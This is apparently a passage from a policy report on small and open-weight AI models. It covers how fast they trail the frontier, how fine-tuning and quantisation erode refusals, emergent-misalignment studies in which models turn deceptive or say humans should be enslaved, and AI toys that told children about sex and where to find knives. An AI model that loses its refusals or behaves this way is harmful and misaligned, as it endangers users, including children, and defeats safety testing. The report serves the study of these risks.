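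Small models also improve when they reason longer before answering. Microsoft's Phi 4, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5 on the same test, and a reasoning version of the same size scored 68.9 less than five months later. A model that writes ten times as many tokens to reach an answer needs roughly ten times the computing to do so, and none of this counts towards its training compute. According to a comment under *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, training compute used to be a good proxy for what a capability cost, but reasoning models have weakened the connection. Tools also help, because a model that can use a calculator or a search engine doesn't have to do the sums itself or store the facts in its parameters.

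Estimates of the speed vary a lot. Epoch AI calculates from its capabilities index, which combines many tests, that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP when the EU adopted its AI Act would now take about 1.1 × 10²³, close to the Act's lower threshold. The doubling every nine months cited earlier comes to only 2.5 times a year, while the LessWrong post just mentioned has sixtyfold in its title. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark result also fell by a factor of five to ten each year, though cheaper hardware and competition account for some of this.

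### Puri's leaderboard and simulated campaigns

Puri measured the trend in parameters instead of training compute, using a public Hugging Face leaderboard on which more than 5,000 open models had taken the same six tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Puri averaged each model's scores. For a given date and average score, Puri then took all the models that had passed that score and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35 per cent, that size dropped about tenfold in a year. It also fell for other scores between 30 and 50 per cent. Meta's Llama models of all sizes moved towards a similar score of around 45 per cent.

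The second half of the study estimates how much computing a harmful campaign would need. Puri used four documented kinds of campaign: email fraud against a company with about 1,000 employees, a network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted some 65,000 political messages in two weeks, mass production of fake nude images, and phone fraud with a cloned voice. Puri divided each into pieces of text, images and speech, then measured the computing needed for each kind of piece on an older data-centre chip, the NVIDIA V100, assuming models below 30 billion parameters. Puri then ran a simulation that randomly varied the size and length of the campaigns, and widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions to allow for overlooked steps and more efficient software.

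For every campaign, a large part of the estimated range was within the capacity of a single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip. Ten V100s would exceed even the upper estimates, and Puri puts their second-hand price at thousands of dollars. Training a model takes far more compute than generating text with it. Writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a ten-millionth of what it took to train the 8-billion-parameter model.

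To assess whether governments could restrict computing power tightly enough to stop such campaigns, Puri compared them with five ordinary workloads and concluded that each workload needs more computing than any of the campaigns. That conclusion seems too strong. The table compares Puri's figures for the ordinary workloads with a recalculation of the two text campaigns, which uses the study's own inputs and two operations per parameter for each token written, without the tenfold margins.

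| Task | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for fraud for 8 hours | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Writing the messages for the email fraud | 10¹⁵ to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Writing the posts for the fake accounts | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of automated driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
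| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

The two office workloads use less compute than the campaigns. Puri's inputs for email screening multiply to 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 in the paper, but the corrected figure of about 10¹⁶ FLOP would still be at the low end of the campaigns. The policy conclusion still holds for the heavier workloads. A compute limit low enough to block the fake accounts would also stop a biology laboratory from predicting protein structures, and probably stop a shop from training its recommendation engine.

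The tenfold fall in size is less certain than it looks. Developers may tune small models to do well on public tests, as Puri acknowledges, which would make the scores overstate what the models can do. The leaderboard is also old. Its best model averaged 52 per cent, and the newest Llama version in the data is 3.3, so the "past year" in a paper dated January 2026 probably ended in early 2025. The measure also depends on what people choose to upload. If hundreds of hobbyists publish variants of one good small model, the smallest quarter shifts downwards even if nobody has learned to make models any smaller.

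The campaigns are simulations, so they show that an attacker could afford the computing, but not whether the output would fool anyone. Puri says it is not yet fully proven that models this small are good enough, but cites some evidence that they are, at least for persuasion. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. However, the email simulation assumes that the fraudster already has access to the company's accounts, and getting that access may well be the hard part.

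### How long is the lag now?

Epoch AI's estimate of a six to twelve month lag applies to models that run on a graphics card costing under $2,500, which is considerably more powerful hardware than the 16 GB laptop described earlier. One of the models behind the estimate, LG's EXAONE 4.0 with 32 billion parameters, scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent.

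For smaller models, the lag varies more from test to test. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, roughly matching the score of OpenAI's o1-mini from eleven months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 52 per cent, close to the score of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 from more than twenty months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

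The newer estimates mostly cover open-weight models of any size, and the best of those are very large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1,400 GB. The estimates are therefore best read as a minimum lag for small downloadable models, which need further time to catch up with the large ones.

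*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability with 70 short tasks and several longer simulated attacks on computer networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the long attacks it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. Its latest results, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggest that the gap has broadly held since July.

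The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results for the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as equal to a closed model six months older in overall capability and to one four months older in hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the shortest recent figure. It counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

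| Published | Source | What it compares with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Best open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and hacking | About 6 and 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
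| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, benchmark scores | 93 days |

Measured lags tend to be longer on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones, but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, it scored 91.4 against 92.9 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a private test that asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7 against Mythos Preview's 80.1. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as one number because that hides which capabilities the models cover.

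If the 2025 lag for gaming cards still held, they would now run models equal to the frontier models of between December 2025 and June 2026. The June date is hard to believe, because no open-weight model of any size matched a June model on AISI's attacks until November. The longer lag, which corresponds to December 2025, is more likely, and the lag for laptops is probably longer still.

Lower cost can make up for some of the lag. An attempt at one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model made less progress in each attempt, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one Opus attempt.

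### Will cheap models converge with the frontier?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a theoretical reason to expect the gap to close. They start from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past training runs that relates a model's training compute C to its loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The loss can't fall below 1.7 no matter how much compute a developer uses, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by less than the one before.

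Suppose one developer always spends $1,000 on training, while another starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms that improve 2.8 times a year. The second developer's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the second developer is using around 340,000 times as much computing as the first. Under an older scaling law the peak comes at about ten years, so the timing of the peak is much less certain than the eventual narrowing of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to close faster for people who only run models, because the size of model they can run on a fixed budget also grows quickly.

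Their data support only part of this. Models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens have come much closer to the best ones on MMLU-Pro. But when models are grouped by parameter count, the results are inconclusive, and the gap looks constant or even growing. Cheap hosted models may be catching up with the frontier while those small enough to run on a laptop are not.

A small gap in accuracy per step also becomes a large gap on long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent, the first would complete a 32-step task, the length of one of AISI's simulated attacks, 72 per cent of the time and the second 19 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues find that large models keep their advantage for longer on tasks with more steps, which fits AISI's longer lag on long attacks. They are unsure whether their argument holds for models trained by trial and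 error or on data the models generated themselves, because the theory assumes that all models learn to predict the same body of human text. This is a serious reservation because much of the recent progress has come from reasoning models.

### Does testing frontier models give early warning?

The lag gives governments a reason to concentrate on frontier models, because smaller models will later be able to do whatever frontier models can do today. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts closed frontier models about six months ahead of open ones and argues that, if the closed models are safe, there will be six months to warn people and prepare before open models become dangerous. AISI also describes the gap as time to prepare.

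Events in 2026 fit this fairly well. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In a July analysis, AISI warned defenders that they had a short window, but it did not predict that open-weight models would repeat the jump. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which on three new simulated networks performs about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June. Defenders therefore had about five months between the two releases.

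Whether five months is enough depends on who has to respond. A software company can often fix a known flaw in weeks, but the fix still has to reach users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Hospitals need years to replace old equipment. Legislatures are also slow. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months, which is longer than any lag in the table. Models that run on consumer hardware leave more time to respond than the largest open-weight models do, but nobody announces when an 8-billion-parameter derivative gains a particular skill.

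The argument also depends on the assumption that the danger comes from a general ability, such as writing persuasive text or finding flaws in code. Small models learn such abilities from much the same material as large models, and often from the large models' own answers, so tests of frontier models are a reasonable guide to what later small models will be able to do.

Biological design tools, by contrast, may gain an ability before any general chatbot has it. These models learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and help scientists predict or design molecules. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Evaluators can test whether a frontier chatbot gives dangerous laboratory advice, but they learn little from this about what a separate protein model can design. If the chatbot can operate such a tool, however, a frontier test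 could show what the two can do together.

These tools need little computing to run. By Puri's estimate, AlphaFold's predictions for 559 proteins took at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a 700,000th of the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter language model. Puri points out that someone might cause catastrophic harm by using AI to design a deadly pathogen with minimal computing, though they would also need a laboratory to make it. AlphaFold is a tool for ordinary research, so the estimate is evidence of how much computing these tools need, not of how dangerous they are. But any early warning about these models has to come from testing them directly, which is presumably why the revoked American order gave models trained on biological sequences a much lower threshold.

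Other hazards also arise without appearing first in frontier models. Tests on the largest language models could not have revealed the weakness of the Apple Watch's blood-pressure alert. The app that popularised fake nude images in 2019 used a variant of a lightweight image model, long before any law had a compute threshold.

### The case for putting the frontier first

Some evidence suggests that the capability gap between small models and the frontier is widening. Epoch AI finds that its capability index has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A constant four-month lag would equal 2 points at the slower rate and almost 5 at the faster one, so small models can fall further behind in capability even if the lag in months stays the same. The measured gap was larger,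 averaging 8 points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the lag has widened slightly since October 2025, when the estimate was three months.

The difference is clearest in long tasks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a joint test by the British and American institutes, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The institutes' own *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this with an American official's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. The explanation would be that copying answers transfers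 knowledge better than it transfers persistence. This is a guess about one company, but if it is right, distillation may leave small models weakest at the long, autonomous operations that worry evaluators most.

Other results suggest that the lead of closed models is narrowing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* uses a set of long hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of these tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the summer. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, thinks the gap may be shrinking on some of the tasks, although the best closed models are still more reliable. AISI's estimate of the gap also shrank between 2025 and July 2026. Whether the lead is widening or narrowing therefore depends on the ability being measured.

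If frontier models pulled further ahead of small ones, that would still be a good reason to look for new dangers at the frontier, since an evaluator with a limited budget learns more about unprecedented attacks from the strongest model than from another derivative of an old one. It would be a weaker reason to neglect small models, because they keep improving in absolute terms. A small model that can write a convincing fraudulent email remains just as useful to a fraudster after larger models become able to do much more.

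OpenAI has tested how much danger one release could add. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The smaller has about 20 billion parameters and appears in Epoch AI's data on consumer hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training the larger took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, as a determined attacker might. OpenAI trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in a programming environment.

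Even after this, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models without substantially advancing the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is better evidence than an ordinary safety test because it accounts for how people might modify the model after downloading it. It also supports the frontier-first view, since evaluating a model that adds little to what people can already download is a poor use of an evaluator's time. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its researchers could only try the methods available in 2025, while the model's files will still be available when better methods arrive. The baseline for comparing it with other open-weight models also changes as new ones are released.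 If every developer shows that a release adds only a little to the last one, ten releases could together add a great deal even if each passed the test.

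## What happens to a model's safety training when others modify it?

OpenAI was imitating an attacker when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, but most people who modify a model want it to write better code, answer in their company's style or fit on a cheaper machine. These changes can still weaken the model's refusals, because a model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and later training can undo that. The results of a developer's safety tests apply to the model it released and may not hold for a modified version.

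### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it to refuse some requests, either by giving it examples of refusals or by rewarding the safer of two answers. This training changes the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned. Fine-tuning adjusts those parameters again to fit new examples, and if none of the examples involves refusing, nothing in the process preserves the refusals.

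In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken its safety training, making it more likely to comply with harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that as few as 100 harmless examples can do serious damage. Filters for toxic content don't help, because the data contains nothing toxic.

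Wang and colleagues studied how the damage builds up. They gave one copy of a model extra safety training and trained another on harmful answers. Subtracting the original parameters from each copy's parameters gave them a "safe" direction and a "dangerous" direction. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and measured its movement along each direction at every step:

drift at step t = (θₜ − θ₀) · V

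Here θ₀ stands for the original parameters, θₜ for the parameters at step t, and V for the direction, scaled to length one. Drift in the dangerous direction grew throughout training, while drift in the safe direction stayed near zero. The model's safety score, assigned by a separate model that rates answers, fell from about 5 to below 1.

The score was still about 4 after most of the drift had happened, then collapsed even though the drift was slowing down. Someone who tested the model partway through and found it nearly as safe as before could therefore be badly wrong about the finished version.

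One way to preserve a model's safety training is to reinforce it during fine-tuning. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting. In their most effective method, the developer keeps a set of harmful prompts and the safe model's outputs, then penalises the model during fine-tuning for departing from those outputs. In three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, attacks succeeded less often after this method than after standard fine-tuning. However, the method is meant for companies that fine-tune models for customers and already have safety data. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home would have to know that fine-tuning can weaken its safety training, and then find such data.

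### An audit of published derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested derivatives that people had published on Hugging Face. In January 2026 they chose the four recent open-weight models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with the most fine-tuned versions. They collected 2,688 derivatives of these models and kept the 1,298 whose pages contained relevant keywords. A language model then checked whether each page documented the task, training method, data and any safety measures. Only 147 pages documented anything about safety.

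The researchers hand-picked a varied set of eight Llama 3.2 1B derivatives and four Qwen3 1.7B derivatives from the better-documented pages. They compared each with the official version that Meta or Alibaba had trained to follow instructions.

They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, grouped into four axes:

- Safety: five benchmarks of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.
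- Cyber: five benchmarks of requests for help with hacking.
- Excessive refusal: three benchmarks of harmless requests that a cautious model might turn down.
- General ability: two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

A model that complied with 40 per cent of the harmful requests in a benchmark would score 60 on it. The score on each axis is the simple average of its benchmark scores, and higher is always better. About 60 per cent of the prompts were used to develop a repair method, so the scores come from the rest. The table shows how many points each derivative gained or lost compared with the official version.

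| What the derivative was for | Safety | Cyber | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | | | | |
| None (the model before instruction training) | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Conversation, trained on content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
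| Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Deliberate removal of refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Generating calls to other software | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Average | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B** | | | | |
| Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Following instructions, trained on harmful data | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
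| Screening content | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Average | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

The Llama derivatives' safety scores fell by an average of 4.9 points, from 55.8 to 50.9. The first row is the model Meta started from before training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so it isn't really a derivative. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Only one of the eight models improved on safety, though four improved on the cyber axis.

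The Qwen derivatives did not lose safety on average, but only because a large gain offset a large loss. The tool-using model gained 18.5 points on safety while accepting far fewer harmless requests, so it may just refuse more requests of every kind. A company that tested only harmful requests would think this model had improved.

A derivative's intended purpose is a poor guide to its safety. The Llama model trained on content-safety data lost 14.2 points, while the one intended to have its refusals removed lost only 1.9. The second figure is hard to believe and may reflect the measurement more than the model. The official Llama model was already complying with over 40 per cent of harmful requests, which left less room for a drop. The scores also depend on the majority verdict of three language models, which all agreed on only 22 per cent of answers. Han and Takahashi had no human-labelled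 set to check the scores against and describe the point values as directional.

The researchers chose the sample for variety, and it is also biased towards well-documented derivatives, so it can't be used to estimate the average loss across a model hub. Larger models showed no clear pattern either. On average, four derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.4 points on safety, while four of Qwen3.5 27B lost 2.3.

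The repair is a small correction to the parameters, computed once from the official model and added to any of its derivatives without further training. In the Llama group, it raised safety by 8.5 points on average, to slightly above the official model's score. Across all four axes, it recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost in the Llama group (about 55 per cent) and 2.8 of the 7.7 lost in the Qwen group (about 36 per cent). Three Llama derivatives scored worse overall after the repair, and the 27-billion-parameter models' acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 points. The researchers did not test the repair against attackers who adapt to it. Deployers who apply such a repair still have to test the resulting model.

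### Quantisation can change refusals without hurting quality

Kurt's comparison of compressed Llama models found almost no loss of competence at 4 bits, but did not measure refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured both in 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the share of harmful requests refused fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose main quality score rose by 8.5 points. A company that tested safety only when quality looked wrong would have approved this version without a safety test.

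The compression method mattered a lot. Two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, accounted for seven of the nine cases. With Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in all six models. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after the full set of safety checks.

Quantisation can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy with 34.8 per cent. But the copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts, but when Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit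 copy went on to produce harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. Qwen3 4B did not change significantly in either test.

Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the parameters, or replacing them with random noise, had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect, and scaling them up or down changed it roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors that a compression method produces in a particular model. This may explain why Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 to 23 points less often, although the prompts also differed. A deployer can't tell from the label "4-bit" alone whether compression has made a model refuse more or less often.

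Some runtime settings have similar effects without any change to the model file. Software can save space by compressing the working memory that grows during a conversation. In tests reported in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), compressing this memory to 4 bits changed refusal rates by less than 5 points. Mistral 7B's overall rate fell only from 35.6 to 33.4 per cent at this setting, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. At 2 bits, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8 to 13.4 per cent.

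### Emergent misalignment in small models

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe how fine-tuning a model to write insecure code led it to claim, in conversations unrelated to code, that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour across unrelated ones.

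The evidence on small models is mixed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, consistently became misaligned. Three others became misaligned in one of two training runs, and seven models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters did not become misaligned. On this evidence, small models look fairly safe from this kind of misalignment.

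*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before that training, over 95 per cent of its answers were acceptable.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration the model had used up:

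shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

After fine-tuning on bad answers, Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model in the study, had an average shift of about 0.22, the same as a model that misbehaved in 10 per cent of answers before training and 30 per cent afterwards. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.31 and Qwen3 32B 0.20, and Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between shift and model size. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no shift, so the bad answers were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself. Gemma 3 4B also lost almost 6 points of general ability, which might account for some of its errors. Each result comes from a single training run.

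| Model | Parameters | Training data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 13 datasets | Average shift 0.22 | Domingues and colleagues |
| OLMo 3 | 7 billion | Wrong everyday advice | Over 40% of answers misaligned | *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 13 datasets | Average shift 0.24 | Domingues and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | Medical data | 0 to 9% misaligned | Earlier study cited by Schreiber and Goldstein |
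| Seven models | 4 to 120 billion | Insecure code | No significant effect | Schreiber and Goldstein |

The type of training data probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by about half on average, though they used models of 14 to 32 billion parameters and the drop could differ in smaller ones. Model size may still matter, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that medical training also affected larger models more. Results also depend on the test questions. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code, the models scored zero for misalignment on the eight questions most researchers use, yet their answers became more discriminatory, by an average of 0.18.

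A company might accidentally train a model on bad advice by using old support conversations or forum posts without checking them, and a standard safety test could miss the resulting misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then ran a standard jailbreak benchmark, which showed no strong sign of a problem. The model was giving harmful answers to harmless questions, but its handling of harmful questions had barely changed.

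### What to retest after a change

A deployer should test the version it will use, after fine-tuning and compression and with the product's settings, and run the original model on the same prompts for comparison. The prompts should include harmful requests, harmless requests that look risky, and ordinary questions. Li and colleagues found that misalignment was strongest on prompts resembling the training data, so a bank that has fine-tuned a model on financial conversations should ask it many ordinary questions about money. It should also ask about unrelated subjects, because misalignment can spread to them. Tests of general ability are useful but can't replace these tests.

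The comparison needs many prompts. Kaya found that even 8-bit compression, which left overall rates almost unchanged, changed the verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of individual prompts. One new harmful answer is therefore weak evidence that the change made the model less safe, though the deployer may still want to fix it. Kaya used 400 prompts and could measure a change in the compliance rate to within about 4 points. The margin would grow to about 11 points with 50 prompts, more than twice the average safety loss among the Llama derivatives.

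Simpler screening might reduce the work. Kadadekar built a score from changes in the opening words of a model's refusals. The score flagged all ten of the most worrying combinations, including one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the other 35 compressed versions. But Kadadekar tuned it on those same combinations, so it would need recalibrating before being used on other models.

A deployer can learn something from the base model's passing safety result, since most of the Llama fine-tunes stayed within 6 points of the original on safety. But one lost 14 points, and the deployer can't tell from the base model's result whether its own version had a similar drop. The developer can't tell either, because it usually doesn't see the modified model, and few modifications are large enough for the company making them to count as a new model's provider under the EU's test. A company that downloads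 a compressed copy of someone else's fine-tune is using a model that has changed twice since the developer tested it, and possibly nobody has tested the two changes together.

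## What goes wrong when AI is built into everyday products?

Someone who buys a talking toy or a surgical instrument usually can't tell which AI model it uses, or whether the model has changed since anyone tested the product. Some products run small models on their own hardware. Others send each request to a large hosted model, and these products can be poorly monitored too, because the company hosting the model may not know what kind of product the requests come from.

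### A teddy bear running on GPT-4o

In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four toys that hold conversations with children (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*). One toy could not stay connected to the internet long enough to test. Another, a $99 bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, passed what it heard to a language model and spoke the reply. The default was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a hosted model that was among the most capable in the world when it came out in 2024. Owners could switch to other models on a website.

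The testers asked about dangerous household objects, drugs, sex, violence and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Early in a conversation, all three working toys tended to avoid mature topics or refer the child to an adult. In longer conversations, Kumma explained sexual practices in detail and introduced others that the testers had not mentioned. It also told them where to find knives, pills and matches. When running a model from the French company Mistral, it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

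Conversation length seems to have mattered a lot. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as an exchange grows. The Miko 3, a small robot for children aged 5 to 10, retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so the testers could not lead it gradually towards a forbidden subject. This probably made the robot safer, though it also made it duller to talk to.

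OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models, but it lets other companies build children's products with them, provided those companies keep minors safe. FoloToy also changed the setting by putting GPT-4o in a toy bear, which was enough to create a new risk even without fine-tuning or compressing the model.

These tests show what the toys could do, but not how often they harm children. The testers were adults who steered the conversations, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. Common Sense Media (2026), another American advocacy group, judged 27 per cent of AI toy outputs inappropriate for children. Those outputs were also answers to testers' prompts, and none of the toy tests measured harm to an actual child.

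OpenAI could have noticed the problem first, since every default conversation passed through its servers, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG raised it. In a statement carried by Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that it monitors and enforces its rules for every developer. But a question about sex that reaches OpenAI through a business customer looks much the same whether an adult typed it or a five-year-old said it to a toy, so automated checks would have needed information that the product was a teddy bear.

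### Repairs, and the toys that failed twice

FoloToy stopped selling all its toys after PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Twelve days later, the company announced that it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safety systems and had begun to restore sales, according to Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*.

It was hard to find out which model the bear used when it went back on sale. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the website for owners listed two versions of GPT-5.1 among the choices, without indicating the default. Gizmodo found FoloToy's site advertising GPT-4o, while *Chatbot-powered toys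 rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes the bear as using the smaller GPT-4o mini. All four accounts could have been accurate on different days or for different owners. A parent who had read PIRG's report could not have known whether it still applied.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. The table combines its two rounds of tests. The later results come from Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), and the Miko 3 results come from Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

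| Toy | Model | 2025 tests | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
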